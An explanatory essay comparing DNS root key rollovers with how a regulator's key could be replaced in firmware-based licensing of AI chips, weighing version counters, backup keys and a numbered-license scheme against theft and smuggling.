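Replacing a key on many machines takes a long time, even when nobody has stolen the old one. ICANN generated its new DNS root key in April 2024 and began publishing it in January 2025. Most of the computers that check DNS signatures add a new root key automatically after seeing and verifying it for 30 days. Wessels and Arends found that more than 95% of the computers reporting their settings had adopted the new key after about 500 days. In July 2026, about 3.5% of them still had a key that ICANN revoked in 2019.

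ICANN switched to the new key on October 11, 2026, almost two and a half years after creating it. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) relays ICANN's announcement that the change went as planned, though ICANN was assessing reports of some affected systems. ICANN plans to revoke the old key in January 2027. The first replacement, in 2018, was a year late because Verisign and ICANN had seen confusing signals about how many computers were ready.

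This slow schedule works because the old key stays trustworthy during the change and can be used to authenticate the new one. After a theft, the thief could use the old key to authenticate a false replacement. The 30-day wait gives people time to notice, but an authority whose key had been stolen couldn't spend 500 days waiting for everyone to update. DNS operators also want the new key because their systems stop resolving names without it, whereas a smuggler with forged licenses would want to keep the old one.

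### Replacing a license key

In Petrie's firmware design, a firmware update would replace the regulator's key. If the old key is in version 7 and the new one is in version 8, an owner would install version 8 and raise the chip's one-way version counter from 7 to 8, so that the chip could never go back to firmware that trusted the stolen key. The chip would then send a signed statement confirming both steps, and the regulator would license the chip under the new key.

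The counter stops a chip from returning to older firmware but can't force it to update, so a smuggler could stay on version 7 and keep using licenses forged with the stolen key. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each license could specify the oldest firmware version allowed, so that chips would have to update before they could renew. That would work well against owners who put off fixing a fault, but someone who could forge licenses would write in an old version number.

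A counter that never goes down can also cause harm. If version 8 were faulty, owners who had raised the counter couldn't return to version 7 and would have to wait for version 9. A thief with the maker's firmware-signing key could sign malicious firmware with the highest possible version number. Any chip that installed it and raised its counter would then reject all genuine updates. The counter might also have to share the chip's few spare fuses with the license record.

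If a key were stolen under Petrie's 2025 design, honest owners' chips would keep running, but the authority could no longer stop anyone who had the key unless it replaced the chips. If each chip cost $25,000, replacing a batch of 100,000 would cost $2.5 billion, and smugglers wouldn't hand theirs in.

Petrie's proposed backups protect against destruction but not theft, because they are copies of the key that the thief already has. The DNS arrangement limits the risk of extra copies by dividing the key that encrypts them among seven people. A different private key, stored elsewhere as a spare and with its public key already in the chip, could help with both destruction and theft.

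Accepting a license signed with any one of three keys would be the simplest approach, but a poor one, because a thief would need only one key. If each key independently had a 2% chance of being destroyed in a year and a 2% chance of being stolen, the chance of all three being destroyed would be only 0.0008%, but the chance of at least one being stolen would be 5.9%, up from 2% with a single key.

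License numbers could avoid this problem in designs that use them, including the security blocks with counters, although Petrie doesn't describe the idea. Suppose a chip lasts six years and uses one license a month, with each license allowing no more than a month's work. The chip could accept licenses 1 to 24 only if they were signed with the first key, 25 to 48 only with the second, and 49 to 72 only with the third. If someone stole the first key after a year, the authority could immediately start issuing licenses from number 25. Honest owners' chips would then accept the second key and reject everything signed with the first. A smuggled chip that had already used 12 licenses could run for only another 12 months, even if its owner never installed an update.

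Honest owners would lose a year of the chip's life in the early change, because they would skip 12 numbers. The manufacturer could allow for this by building in a fourth key. The authority would have to guard the spare keys separately until it needed them, since a thief who took all of them from one vault could run the chips for the rest of their lives. This method wouldn't work in the main 2025 design, which uses random numbers.
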